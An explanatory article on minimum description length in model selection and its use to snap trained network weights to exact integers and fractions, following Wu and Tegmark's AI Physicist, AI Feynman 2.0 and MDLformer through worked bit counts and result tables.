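# Minimum description length and the snapping of learned models to symbolic formulas

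## Description length, symbolic formulas and the networks they replace

Minimum description length (MDL) is a rule for choosing between models of the same data. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it in an agreed code. Under MDL, the best model is the one that minimizes the total bits needed to describe the model and then the data with the model's help. Statisticians use the rule to decide, for example, how many terms a polynomial should have. Physicists and machine-learning researchers have also applied it to neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that are tuned in training until the outputs match the data.

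A trained network may predict very well without giving anyone a law to write down. Sometimes a short formula predicts equally well, and a number that training left as a long decimal lies very close to an integer or a simple fraction. Snapping replaces such a number with an integer (including zero) or a simple fraction. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the replacement is accepted if it reduces the total number of bits.

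Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, introduced the minimum description length rule for time series. The number of digits needed to write down a recorded series depends on the model assumed to have generated it, so minimising that number estimates the model's structure and its real-valued parameters together. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, had already tied prior probabilities to the lengths of the computer inputs that produce a sequence. According to Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Rissanen did not know that work at the time and was inspired by a 1965 paper by Andrey Kolmogorov.

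### The two-part code

A sender and a receiver both know twenty settings of an instrument, x = 1 to 20. Only the sender has the readings y. Each reading is a whole number from 0 to 255, so each takes 8 bits to send uncompressed and all twenty take 160.

Suppose that y is close to 3x, with twelve readings equal to 3x, four one above it and four one below. The sender can then transmit a slope, followed only by the errors. The sender and receiver have agreed on formulas of the form y = ax, with predictions rounded to the nearest whole number, and on how to encode the slope and errors. One bit indicates whether the slope is a whole number. A whole number from 0 to 15 takes 4 more bits, and a slope with a fractional part takes 12 more (4 for the whole part, 8 for a fraction in steps of 1/256). An error of zero takes 1 bit, and an error of one in either direction takes 2.

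| Message | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| y = 3x, then the errors | 5 | 12 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 28 | 33 |
| y = 3.027x, then the errors | 13 | 14 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 26 | 39 |

The model bits encode the formula, including its parameters. The data bits here encode the formula's errors, which let a receiver who has the formula recover the data. In Grünwald's notation, the goal is to minimise L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D is the data.

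The finer slope, 3 + 7/256, also matches the readings at x = 19 and x = 20. This saves 2 data bits but adds 8 model bits, so MDL selects 3. If the same pattern held over 200 readings in the same range, the finer slope would save 20 data bits and still add only 8 model bits, so MDL would select it instead. MDL penalizes overfitting in the same way. A polynomial of degree 19 can pass through all twenty points, but its twenty coefficients, at 13 bits each, take 260 bits, more than the original table.

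### Code lengths and probabilities

The errors in the example could be coded as 0 for no error, 10 for one too high and 11 for one too low. This code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can read a run of codewords without commas between them. Hansen and Yu, in *Model Selection and the Principle of Minimum Description Length*, give the string 0001110, which splits only into 0, 0, 0, 11 and 10. The codewords 0, 10 and 01 would be ambiguous, since 010 could be 0 followed by 10 or 01 followed by 0.

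Short codewords are scarce, because using one rules out every longer string that begins with it. A coin makes the limit exact. Toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop when the string matches a codeword. The chance of stopping at a particular codeword of length L is 2^−L. In a prefix-free code no toss sequence can stop at two different codewords, so these chances belong to mutually exclusive events and cannot add up to more than one:

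Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies it has a prefix-free code with those lengths. The terms for the three error codewords add up to exactly the limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

A codeword of length L can therefore be treated as having probability 2^−L, and an outcome with probability P under a model has an ideal code length of −log₂ P bits. Real codewords have whole-number lengths, but rounding adds at most one bit to an entire message, and MDL practitioners ignore it because they need only the lengths. In the example, errors with frequencies of 12, 4 and 4 in twenty would have ideal lengths of 0.74, 2.32 and 2.32 bits, reducing the data bits from 28 to 27.4.

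One can use a code without believing that the matching probabilities generated the data. But if they did, Claude Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no other code is shorter on average. Grünwald therefore regards −log₂ P(D|H) as the only reasonable count of the data bits. There is no such natural choice for the model bits, whose number depends on the language in which sender and receiver agree to write formulas.

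With measured quantities, the errors are usually decimals and are commonly assumed to follow a normal distribution. The data bits for N points then equal (N/2) log₂ of the mean squared error, plus a term that is the same for every candidate formula, so halving all the errors saves one bit per point.

A short description is informative because few data sets have one. Grünwald shows that a fixed code can shorten at most a fraction 2^−k of all binary strings of a given length by more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on fair coin tosses is therefore below one in a million. This holds only if sender and receiver fix the code before they see the data, because afterwards anyone can design a code that represents the observed string as "1".

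### Why nobody can compute the shortest description

The most general way to encode data is as a program in a general programming language. A program that prints 2,500 copies of 0001 is far shorter than the 10,000 bits it prints. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then halts. *Meaningful Information* treats this shortest program as having two parts as well, a description of a machine followed by the input from which that machine rebuilds the data.

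No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, which would otherwise be the obvious quantity to minimise. If a ten-million-bit program could return the complexity of any string, a few added lines would let it go through all strings, shortest first, and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a billion bits or less. The extended program would be barely longer than ten million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of a billion bits or less can print, which is a contradiction. Running every program in order of length does not work either, because some never halt and no general test can identify which ones.

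Any program that prints the data gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, so one can always show that one description is shorter than another, but not, in general, that it is the shortest. Practical MDL therefore uses a code restricted enough that the shortest description within it can be computed. Hansen and Yu describe Rissanen's restriction, which admits only descriptions that correspond to probability distributions. Every restricted code misses some regularities. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but a code made only of low-degree polynomials cannot shorten their description.

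### What a fitted parameter costs

A real number has infinitely many digits, so the sender has to stop somewhere. Where to stop depends on the amount of data.

Let the sender round a parameter to a grid with spacing w, over a range R. Naming a grid point takes log₂(R/w) bits. Rounding also makes the fit slightly worse. Near the best-fitting value, the data bits rise with the square of the displacement and in proportion to N, because every data point contributes. Halving the spacing therefore costs one more model bit and cuts the rounding penalty to a quarter. The sum is smallest when w is proportional to 1/√N, which is also how the statistical uncertainty of the parameter shrinks. Putting that spacing into log₂(R/w) gives

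½ log₂ N + a constant.

At this optimum, rounding adds about 0.7 bits to the description length on average, regardless of N. More digits would mostly describe sampling noise. A parameter fitted to 100 points should be encoded with about 3.3 bits plus the constant, and one fitted to 10,000 points with about 6.6 bits plus the constant. Each additional bit of precision requires four times as much data.

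Grünwald reaches the same figure using Markov chains, the simplest of which is a biased coin. After N tosses, the frequency of heads can take N + 1 values, so naming one takes log₂(N + 1) bits. This grid is finer than necessary, and a spacing of order 1/√N halves the leading term. With that spacing, k parameters together take (k/2) log₂ N bits plus a constant.

A Bayesian calculation produces the same term without rounding. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) average a formula's fit over all values its parameters might take, instead of using only the best values. Each added parameter enlarges the space of settings that fit badly, which lowers the average. They count k + 1 parameters because the noise level is also unknown.

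The number of bits needed to encode a fixed fraction such as 3/2 does not grow with N, while the number needed for a fitted decimal does. If the true value is 3/2, the advantage of snapping therefore grows with more data.

With few data points, though, the constant that the (k/2) log N formula leaves out can decide which model MDL selects. Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, stresses that modern versions of MDL go well beyond that formula. Grünwald's tutorial compares two laws of perception, Stevens' y = ax^b and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b), each with two parameters. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt drew samples of four points from Fechner's law with noise added, and Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the trials. Stevens' law is more flexible, a difference that can't be seen by counting parameters.

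The difficulty is greater for networks, because the derivation assumes that the fit worsens sharply on both sides of one best value, and networks with more weights than data points seldom meet that condition. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that a two-part code for a network requires rounding the weights to a chosen precision, and that this choice shifts the balance between model bits and data bits. They instead use the prequential code, which sends no weights. The receiver trains an identical network on the data received so far, and encoding the next item takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that this network gave it.

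### Symbolic regression and the Pareto frontier

Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a formula that a person has chosen. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes a common method, the genetic algorithm. It starts from a population of random formulas, discards those that fit the data badly, and makes new ones by altering a piece of a survivor or swapping pieces between two survivors.

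A search for formulas that optimized only accuracy would end with enormous formulas that reproduce the noise. Most programs therefore record complexity separately, often by representing the formula as a tree and counting its nodes. The straight line a + bx has five nodes: the plus sign, the times sign, a, b and x. The Pareto frontier is the set of formulas for which no other formula is both simpler and more accurate.

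Users still have to choose a formula from the frontier. Many look for an "elbow", the point after which extra complexity improves accuracy only slightly. Desmond objects that such rules have no rigorous justification and can radically change the answer. Description length removes the need for them by measuring complexity and error in the same unit. In his scheme, the form of a formula with k nodes drawn from n kinds of symbol takes k log₂ n bits, not counting the bits for its constants. A straight line built from four kinds of symbol (plus, times, variable, constant) takes 10 bits.

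Node counts also don't reflect the complexity of constants, which matters for snapping. In the instrument example, y = 3x and y = 3.027x have three nodes each, and the second fits better, so y = 3x drops off the frontier. But the description length of y = 3x is six bits shorter. A search for exact integers and fractions needs a complexity measure that scores 3 as simpler than 3.027.

### Law, network and formula

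Snapping involves three functions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Replacing a trained network with a symbolic formula involves three functions. The first is the law that generated the data. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo assume that each observed y equals m*(x, θ*) plus random noise, where m* is the true formula and θ* its true parameters. Exact recovery means finding that formula with its integers and fractions exactly right. The second is the trained network, which approximates the law where it had data and may behave quite differently elsewhere. The third is the formula that a researcher puts in the network's place.

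Without air resistance, a stone falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds. Suppose a network is trained on times up to two seconds, using the common type of unit whose output is a straight line with one kink. Past its last kink, the network's output is also a straight line. If that line keeps the slope the network had at two seconds, the network predicts a fall of about 176 metres after ten seconds, while the law gives 490. The snapped formula 4.9t² is then exactly right about the stone, but at ten seconds it differs from the network's prediction by more than 300 metres. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the researcher wanted to know about the stone or the network. Comparing description lengths can miss this difference, because on times up to two seconds the formula's errors are tiny whether measured against the stone or the network.

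*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that yields it. By that definition, a network with a million weights may compute a function with a very short description, and a researcher searching for a formula is trying to find that shorter hypothesis.

MDL does not imply that the shortest description is the law behind the data. Grünwald calls the preference for simple models a strategy for learning from limited data, and denies that it rests on a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. Rissanen went further and wanted the theory to avoid assuming a "true" distribution.

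Researchers who snap networks to find laws make a bolder claim. Wu and Tegmark (2019), whose program in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* has its own rules for assigning description lengths to numbers, want to learn that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 rather than 1.99999314, and they think a short formula that fits this closely is probably the law. Researchers who take the statistical view reply that a description length is only as good as the code and the noise model behind it. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, put faithfulness before brevity, so an explanation must match the network's behaviour even on inputs unlike those used to build the explanation.

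## The case for snapping: from a trained network to an exact law

The case for snapping starts with why a physicist cares whether the exponent in the law of gravity is 2 or 1.99999314. An exponent of exactly 2 is expected if an influence spreads evenly over the surface of a growing sphere, while nobody has a reason to expect the decimal. Wu and Tegmark grant that someone who only needs predictions has little reason to care about the difference.

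The AI Physicist, a program first described in 2018 and published in 2019, turns trained networks into formulas with exact numbers wherever the data allow it. Its creators call it a toy with a "quite limited" goal. The program fits different theories to different parts of the data, simplifies each theory, partly by snapping, then merges similar theories and stores them for reuse.

Wu and Tegmark point out that physicists have done well by preferring simple theories, even when they defined simplicity vaguely. They say this preference helped discard phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) and the ether (a medium that supposedly carried light). Description length makes the preference precise enough for a computer to apply. If training produces a parameter of 1.4999917, they take it as a hint that the value may be 3/2, then check that against the data. The check is needed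 because a decimal can land near a fraction by chance.

### What each number costs

The check requires a price in bits for every number. Wu and Tegmark use three formulas:

- an integer m costs log₂(1 + |m|)
- a fraction m/n costs log₂[(1 + |m|)n]
- a real number r costs ½ log₂(1 + (r/ε)²)

The description length of an integer m is roughly its number of binary digits. The formula adds 1 so that zero has a description length of zero. A fraction's description length is the sum of those of its numerator and denominator. For a real number r, ε is the precision floor, the size below which a difference between two numbers adds almost no bits. If r is well above the floor, its description length is about that of the integer nearest to r/ε.

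The model bits are the sum of the bits needed to encode each parameter. Prediction errors are real numbers too, so the same formula gives the data bits. The scheme counts bits only for the numbers in a formula, whereas Desmond's also counts them for each operator and variable.

| Number | Treated as | Bits at ε = 2^−14 | Bits at ε = 2^−32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | integer | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | integer | 1.6 | 1.6 |
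| 3/2 | fraction | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.4999917 | real number | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.00000006 | real number | almost 0 | 8.0 |

With ε = 2^−14, or about 0.00006, dividing the parameter 1.4999917 by ε gives roughly 24,576. The base-2 logarithm of that is 14.6, so the parameter takes about 14.6 bits to describe. The fraction 3/2 takes log₂(4 × 2) = 3 bits, so snapping the parameter to 3/2 shortens the model description by 11.6 bits.

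Any rise in the data bits would offset some of this saving. Snapping moves the parameter by 0.0000083, about a seventh of ε. If the predictions were otherwise perfect and each moved by the same amount, each would need an extra 0.013 bits, and it would take about 880 of them to cancel the saving. If 3/2 is the true value, the errors should shrink instead, so the data bits should not rise.

Wu and Tegmark set ε to 2^−32 in their experiments unless they state otherwise. With that floor, the decimal takes 32.6 bits, so the fraction saves almost 30. But a shift of 0.0000083 is about 36,000 times ε and would add 15 bits for each prediction that had been perfect, so two such predictions would cancel the saving. With a finer floor, a correct snap saves more bits and a wrong one is much easier to detect, provided the data are accurate enough to show the difference.

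This rule is cruder than the statistical one, under which a parameter's precision grows with the amount of data and takes ½ log₂ N bits to encode. Here the researcher picks ε, and a given decimal takes the same number of bits whether there are a hundred data points or a million. In his doctoral thesis, *Intelligence, physics and information*, Wu (2020) compares the AI Physicist's total with other machine learning objectives that add a prediction loss to β times a complexity term. Researchers usually have to choose β. When both terms are in bits, β is 1, but the choice of ε still partly sets the balance between them. Halving ε means that snapping a sizeable decimal saves one more bit, while the difference in data bits between two formulas hardly changes as long as all their errors are far above the floor.

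Wu and Tegmark acknowledge that their code lengths are approximate, since a code that marks where each integer ends needs somewhat more than log₂ n bits for the number n. Their lengths violate the Kraft inequality because, for the natural numbers, the terms 2^−L add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The receiver would also need a signal for whether the next number is an integer, a fraction or a decimal. Because the options for a single parameter differ by 11.6 or 30 bits, these omissions should seldom change the decision.

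A bigger gap is that the formulas count only integers and fractions as simple. They treat √2 as an arbitrary decimal, even though a short program can compute it. Wu and Tegmark note that describing √2 would take a gigabyte at an extreme setting of ε.

### Training with a moving precision floor

Most of the tests used simulated worlds in which a ball moves around a square box. Each quadrant of the box has its own law of motion. The program receives only the ball's successive positions and must predict each one from the previous two.

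In this program, a theory is a prediction function paired with a classifier that identifies where the function applies. Both begin as neural networks. Up to four theories train at the same time, and the loss at each data point is the harmonic mean of the numbers of bits needed to encode their errors. Suppose one theory's error takes 1 bit and another's takes 9, giving a harmonic mean of 1.8. Taking half a bit off the better theory's error lowers the mean to 0.95, while the same reduction for the worse theory lowers it only to 1.79. Training therefore concentrates on whichever theory already fits the point best, and the theories come to specialise in different regions.

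The number of bits needed to describe an error is awkward to minimise directly. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it works poorly where the loss has little slope. For errors much larger than ε, the number of bits grows nearly logarithmically with the error. Halving an error saves about one bit whether the error was 1 or 0.001, so the curve is almost flat where the fit is bad. The curve is also concave there, and training can get stuck.

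Wu and Tegmark get around this by annealing ε, starting with a large value and lowering it in stages. They begin at ε = 10, in a box only 4 units wide. For errors below ε, the loss is proportional to the squared error, so training starts out as ordinary least squares and reaches a good approximate fit. After each round they reset ε to the median prediction error. The theories compete for the data in the first five rounds, and in the last two each trains only on its own region. As ε falls, the loss gives more weight to refining predictions that are already good and less to points that no theory predicts well.

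### From weights to a formula

After training, the program simplifies each prediction function in a fixed order.

1. It merges successive layers that have no nonlinearity between them. In the ball worlds the prediction networks are entirely linear, so all three layers collapse into one. About 130 weights and biases become ten numbers, namely eight coefficients and two constants.
2. It tries setting the weights on the earliest inputs to zero, which favours laws that depend only on the recent past. A ball's next position depends on its velocity, and one position gives no velocity, so in these worlds both inputs have to stay.
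3. It snaps parameters to integers, starting with whichever parameter is closest to one.
4. It snaps parameters to fractions, starting with the most promising candidate among all the parameters that remain.
5. It converts the network into a symbolic expression that a computer algebra system can manipulate.

To test each change, the program saves a copy of the model, makes the change, refits the parameters that are still free and recomputes the total number of bits. Refitting matters because parameters can compensate for each other. If training has left 1.9998 and −0.9998 where the law has 2 and −1, the two errors nearly cancel, since the ball's successive positions are close together. Snapping only the first number to 2 would leave the second number's error uncancelled, and refitting lets the second number move towards −1 before the program counts the bits.

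In the simplest version of the algorithm, the program restores the copy as soon as the total rises, then goes on to the next kind of step. Wu and Tegmark's program instead keeps the best function found so far and moves on from a kind of step only after four changes in a row have failed to lower the total. It can therefore accept a slightly longer description on the way to a shorter one.

### Continued fractions as a source of candidates

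A typical decimal has a nearest integer but no nearest fraction, because fractions with larger denominators can always get closer. The program therefore tries a short list of fractions taken from the parameter's continued fraction. It builds the continued fraction by recording the number's whole part, inverting what is left over, and repeating both steps on the result. Stopping after one, two, three or more whole parts gives increasingly accurate fractions.

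The number 1.6666633 yields the whole parts 1, 1, 1, 1 and 33,002. Stopping after each of them in turn gives these candidates, with ε = 2^−14:

| Candidate | Bits for the fraction | Bits for the remaining difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| 3/2 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| 5/3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 165013/99008 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.9 |

The number takes 14.7 bits as a plain decimal. By the program's own measure, 5/3 takes ten bits fewer, and it is the only candidate that saves much. The example comes from *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (Alhousseini, Chemissany and colleagues, 2019), a review that retells the algorithm but pairs the number with 3/2.

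The first three sums are nearly equal because a larger denominator generally adds about as many bits to the fraction as it removes from the remaining difference. A fraction from this list with denominator n lies within 1/n² of the number. Stating the fraction takes about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant, and its closeness shortens the description of the remaining difference by about 2 log₂ n bits. The sum falls sharply only when the number is much closer to the fraction than 1/n². For 5/3, that bound is 0.11, and the actual difference is 0.0000034.

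Wu and Tegmark plot the same two quantities for π, with errors stated to 14 decimal places. By their measure, the candidates 3, 22/7, 333/106 and 355/113 each take a total of between 40 and 48 bits, and π itself takes 48 as a decimal. The totals vary a little, and 355/113 happens to have a low one, but none drops as sharply as the total at 5/3. Irrational numbers generally show no such drop.

The program uses the sum in the table only to choose which candidate to try first. The sum treats a change in the parameter as if it were a change in a prediction, so the program can compute it quickly without going back to the data. Whether it accepts a candidate still depends on the real data bits after refitting.

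### A ball under constant gravity

One of the simulated worlds had a uniform gravitational field in its lower-left quadrant. After its layers had collapsed, the trained network predicted the ball's next horizontal position there as

x(t+2) = 1.9999999 x(t+1) − 0.99999994 x(t) − 0.00000012 y(t+1) + 0.00000006 y(t) + 0.01088213

with a similar equation for the vertical position y. Snapping turned the pair into

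x(t+2) = 2x(t+1) − x(t) + 0.010882

y(t+2) = 2y(t+1) − y(t) − 0.007762

| | Model bits | Data bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network after collapsing its layers | 212.7 | 2524.1 | 2736.8 |
| Snapped formula | 55.6 | 2519.6 | 2575.2 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the eight coefficients. At ε = 2^−32 they take about 162 bits as decimals and 5.2 bits as integers. Even the four tiny ones, which have almost no effect on the predictions, take about 32 bits in total before snapping sets them to zero. The two constants stay as decimals and account for the other 50.5 model bits.

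The data bits also fell, by 4.5. Rounding a well-fitted parameter normally makes the fit a little worse, but here it made the fit slightly better, as one would expect if 2 and −1 are the true values and training had missed them slightly. The errors were around 10^−7, about the rounding error of the single-precision arithmetic that neural-network software uses by default, so the network had probably come about as close to the integers as it could.

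If a ball accelerates at a constant rate g and its position is recorded at intervals of Δt, then x(t+2) = 2x(t+1) − x(t) + g(Δt)². The integers 2 and −1 are the same for every constant force, and only the last term depends on the strength of the field. The simulation used an interval of 0.05, so dividing the two constants by (Δt)² gives accelerations of about 4.35 and −3.10. (The paper mistakenly multiplies by (Δt)².) The simulation drew these accelerations at random between −5 and 5, so there were no simple values to find, and leaving the constants as decimals was correct.

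Snapping the coefficients to exactly 2 and −1 is nonetheless a physical assumption that no drag acts on the ball. If drag slowed the ball by 2% at each step, the coefficients would be 1.98 and −0.98.

Exact coefficients also make it possible to merge theories from different worlds. The program sorts its formulas into groups with similar description lengths, and one group, with lengths from 48.86 to 55.63 bits, contained gravity laws. It then compares the formulas in a group position by position. A coefficient that is identical in all of them stays, and one that differs becomes a free parameter. The outcome was a general law of uniform gravity:

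x(t+2) = 2x(t+1) − x(t) + p₁

y(t+2) = 2y(t+1) − y(t) + p₂

The comparison tests for exact equality, so it relies on snapping. If one formula had kept 1.9999999 and another 2.0000001, the program would have turned the 2 into a free parameter as well. With the exact integer, the program can distinguish what all gravity worlds share from what varies between them.

### Forty worlds

Wu and Tegmark ran the program on 40 such worlds, one after another. Each quadrant had free motion, uniform gravity, a spring, or electric and magnetic fields. In five worlds, they tuned the magnetic field to make some coefficients fractions such as 1/3 and 1/4, so the program had to snap to fractions as well as integers.

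They count a region as solved only if every integer and fraction in its law is exactly right and every irrational coefficient is accurate to within 10^−4. A world counts as solved if all its regions are. A program can fail by leaving a decimal where the law has a fraction, or by rounding a number that should have stayed a decimal.

"Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning" compares the AI Physicist with an ordinary network that has a similar number of parameters, and with a version of the AI Physicist that has no stored theories from earlier worlds.

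| | Ordinary network | AI Physicist without past experience | AI Physicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds solved | 0% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Median of log₁₀ mean squared error | −3.89 | −13.95 | −13.88 |
| Median model bits | 11,338.7 | 198.9 | 198.9 |
| Median passes through the data to reach an error of 10^−4 | never reached in 21 of the 40 worlds | 330 | 45 |

Past experience mostly made learning faster and raised the number of solved worlds only from 36 to 37. The journal version, Wu and Tegmark's *Toward an artificial intelligence physicist for unsupervised learning* (2019), gives the results world by world. The full program solved all 20 worlds with two laws, 13 of the 15 with three, and four of the five with four. Each of the three failures involved a single region, so the program solved 102 of the 105 regions. It solved all five worlds with fractional coefficients.

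These figures are somewhat flattering, since each is the best of ten runs from different random starting weights. They also exclude points where the ball had just bounced or crossed into another quadrant, which Wu and Tegmark handle separately.

The ordinary network's 0% is weaker evidence about snapping than it seems, because nobody snapped that network, and a network with unrounded weights has practically no chance of containing an exact 2. It also had to cover all the quadrants with a single function, and it trained on a different loss. Those differences probably account for most of the billionfold gap in accuracy, because in the gravity region the coefficients were already right to about 10^−7 before snapping. The published comparisons do not include a run of the same program with snapping switched off or replaced by a simple rounding rule, which would have isolated the contribution of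 description length.

### Why these worlds suit the method

Away from the boundaries, every law in the ball worlds is a linear equation that gives the next position from the previous two. A collapsed linear network has the same form, so the program only had to find ten numbers per region and recognise which of them were exact, without searching for the form of the law.

The positions also contained no measurement noise, so Wu and Tegmark could set ε to 2^−32 and still learn something from differences of that order. Noise in real measurements would make the estimated coefficients much less precise. The ball's initial speed is no more than half a unit per second, so at first it moves at most 0.025 units between observations. A measurement error of 0.01, or 0.25% of the box's width, would be comparable to that motion, and distinguishing 2 from 1.99 would require far more data.

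Snapping had another advantage in these tests because Wu and Tegmark, to avoid nearly degenerate cases, discarded any world in which a non-integer parameter was within 0.0015 of an integer. For a spring along the horizontal axis, the coefficient in the place of the 2 is 2cos(ωΔt), where ω is the frequency. The slowest springs in the test have a coefficient of 1.9975. A slower spring would have a coefficient even closer to 2, and snapping it to 2 would remove the spring from the law. With such cases excluded, and with the network accurate to about 10^−7, a rule that rounded every coefficient within 0.001 of an integer would probably have found the same integers. Description length is more useful for fractions, where a fixed tolerance isn't enough and some rule has to weigh closeness against the size of the denominator.

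The tests also did not include Newton's law of gravitation, the example that motivates the work. The fields in the ball worlds are uniform or follow a spring law, so there is no inverse-square force and no exponent is a fitted parameter. Recovering the 2 in 2x(t+1) is evidence that the procedure can identify exact coefficients in an equation whose form is given. It is weaker evidence that the procedure could find the 2 in Newton's law, because the program would first have to arrive at a formula containing a power of the distance.

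Wu and Tegmark also tested a harder system, a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Each pendulum carried an electric charge, and they swung through two different electric fields. Their motion is chaotic and strongly nonlinear. The prediction networks had six layers of nonlinear units and over 100,000 weights. Because the units were nonlinear, the layers could not be merged, so there was no short list of coefficients to snap.

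The program solved none of the seven pendulum worlds exactly. It told the two fields apart better than the ordinary network did, with a median accuracy of 91.0% against 76.9%, but its prediction error was about the same, at around 4 × 10^−4. Exact recovery may have been impossible, because the networks had to predict a double pendulum's position a twentieth of a second later. Nobody knows a closed formula for that, although the equations for the pendulum's accelerations fit on a few lines.

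Wu and Tegmark conclude that the program needs better ways to simplify complicated networks while keeping total description length as the criterion. They name symbolic regression as one candidate.

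## The same criterion in symbolic regression, program extraction and small recurrent networks

The AI Physicist could find exact numbers only in an equation whose form was given in advance. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that also searches for the form. The program reuses the description lengths that Wu and Tegmark, who also worked on this paper, had assigned to integers, fractions and decimals.

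### Finding the form as well as the numbers

The program receives a table of inputs and outputs and first trains an ordinary network on it. The trained network estimates the unknown function's value and slopes between the points in the table. The slopes can show that the problem splits into smaller ones. If a function of x, y and z depends on x and y only through their product, the ratio of its slopes in the x and y directions is y/x, whatever the value of z. When the ratio of the network's slopes does not depend on z, the program looks for a combination of x and y that explains this ratio, replaces the pair with one new variable and starts again on the smaller problem. It solves the remaining pieces by fitting polynomials and by trying short formulas in order of complexity.

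In one test the program had to find the rule for adding four velocities in special relativity, with the speed of light set to 1. It found that the first two velocities appear only in the combination (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂) and replaced them with a single variable. The third velocity combined with this variable in the same way. That left a function of two variables, which a brute-force search could find.

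The program uses the network only to take measurements, not as something to explain, and avoids evaluating it outside the region where it was trained.

A formula's model bits are the bits for its numbers plus k log₂ n for k symbols of n kinds, as in Desmond's scheme. The kinetic energy formula mv²/2 takes 13.6 bits. The program measures accuracy as the average number of bits per prediction error, with a precision floor of 2^−30. This measure also limits the influence of outliers. The program keeps every formula on the Pareto frontier of model bits and accuracy instead of adding the two quantities.

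At the end of the search, the program converts the fractions in the surviving formulas to decimals and refits them. It then adds copies in which parameters are snapped to zero, an integer or a fraction. For example, it makes three integer-snapped copies of a formula with three decimal parameters, rounding the parameter closest to an integer in the first copy, the closest two in the second and all three in the third. The AI Physicist had to accept or reject each snap as it went along, but this program can keep both the snapped and unsnapped versions on the frontier and leave the choice for later.

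Udrescu and colleagues run the search on 90% of the table and make that choice by picking the formula with the fewest error bits on the other 10%. Model bits therefore help decide which formulas survive, but not which of the survivors is chosen. For formulas of different form, this should seldom matter if the table is large, because saving 0.03 error bits per point over 1,000 points offsets 30 extra model bits.

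The difference matters more for snapping. With noisy data, an exact 2 and a fitted 2.0003 predict the held-back points about equally well, with only a slight average advantage for the exact value. If the program added up model bits and data bits, the 2 would start with an advantage of about 29 bits.

Fractions also help when the true constants are not simple. One test formula was β = 213.80940889(1 − e^(−0.54723748542α)). For this formula and three others that the first version of AI Feynman had failed to find, the program first found an approximation with fractions, then recovered the decimals by gradient descent.

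### How much noise the formulas survive

Udrescu and colleagues tested the program on 100 physics formulas from the Feynman Symbolic Regression Database, adding random noise of increasing size to the outputs. They count a formula as found only if the winning candidate is mathematically equivalent to it, with any irrational constants correct to within 0.01%. For each program, the table counts the formulas by the largest noise level at which the program still found them. The largest level tested was 10^−1.

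| Largest noise tolerated | First AI Feynman | AI Feynman 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−1 | 0 | 73 |
| 10^−2 | 39 | 15 |
| 10^−3 | 35 | 10 |
| 10^−4 | 21 | 2 |
| 10^−5 | 5 | 0 |

More noise raises the true formula's error bits until it fits no better than simpler approximations, which then replace it on the frontier. The improvement over the first version is large, but the new program did not only add bit counting. It also had better tests for splitting a formula into parts and a statistical rule for rejecting bad candidates early, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these changes.

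In one of the failures, the program chose a shorter formula over the correct one. For an electron in a certain state of the hydrogen atom, the probability of finding it in a given direction varies as cos²θ, but the program chose cos(cos θ). By the program's measure of length, cos(cos θ) has three symbols of two kinds and takes 3 bits, while cos θ × cos θ has five symbols of three kinds and takes 7.9 bits. After shifting and rescaling, the two functions differ by at most about 0.02 over the range tested. The program estimated the probabilities from random samples, and the estimate was too rough to tell the two functions apart.

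Udrescu and colleagues are fairly relaxed about such cases because they value approximate formulas too, and they note the mainstream view that all known formulas in science are approximations. On that view, the program succeeds when it finds a short, accurate formula. But cos(cos θ) is a problem for anyone who takes a close fit by a short formula as evidence of a law.

### Description length as a guide for the search

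Most symbolic regression programs keep whichever candidates have the smallest errors. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic regression via MDLformer-guided search*, argue that error is a poor guide, because a formula one step from the right one may fit very badly. A search for E = 2U(1 − cos kd), one of the benchmark formulas, makes progress when it forms the product kd, but kd alone predicts E badly. The number of symbols still needed does fall, from ten when the formula is written in terms of U, k and d to eight when a single variable stands for kd.

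Nobody can compute the length of the shortest formula for arbitrary data, so Yu and colleagues trained a network, MDLformer, to estimate it. They generated random formulas, simplified each with computer algebra, counted its symbols and computed data from it, producing about 131 million examples. The network takes a table of numbers and returns an estimated symbol count. Its typical error is about 4 symbols, for formulas that average 25. The search only requires ranking two candidates by how close they are to the goal, and the network ranks 89% of pairs correctly.

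The search program builds up partial results such as kd and favours those that, according to the network, need only a short formula to reach the output. Once the partial results are close enough, it fits a weighted sum of them to the data.

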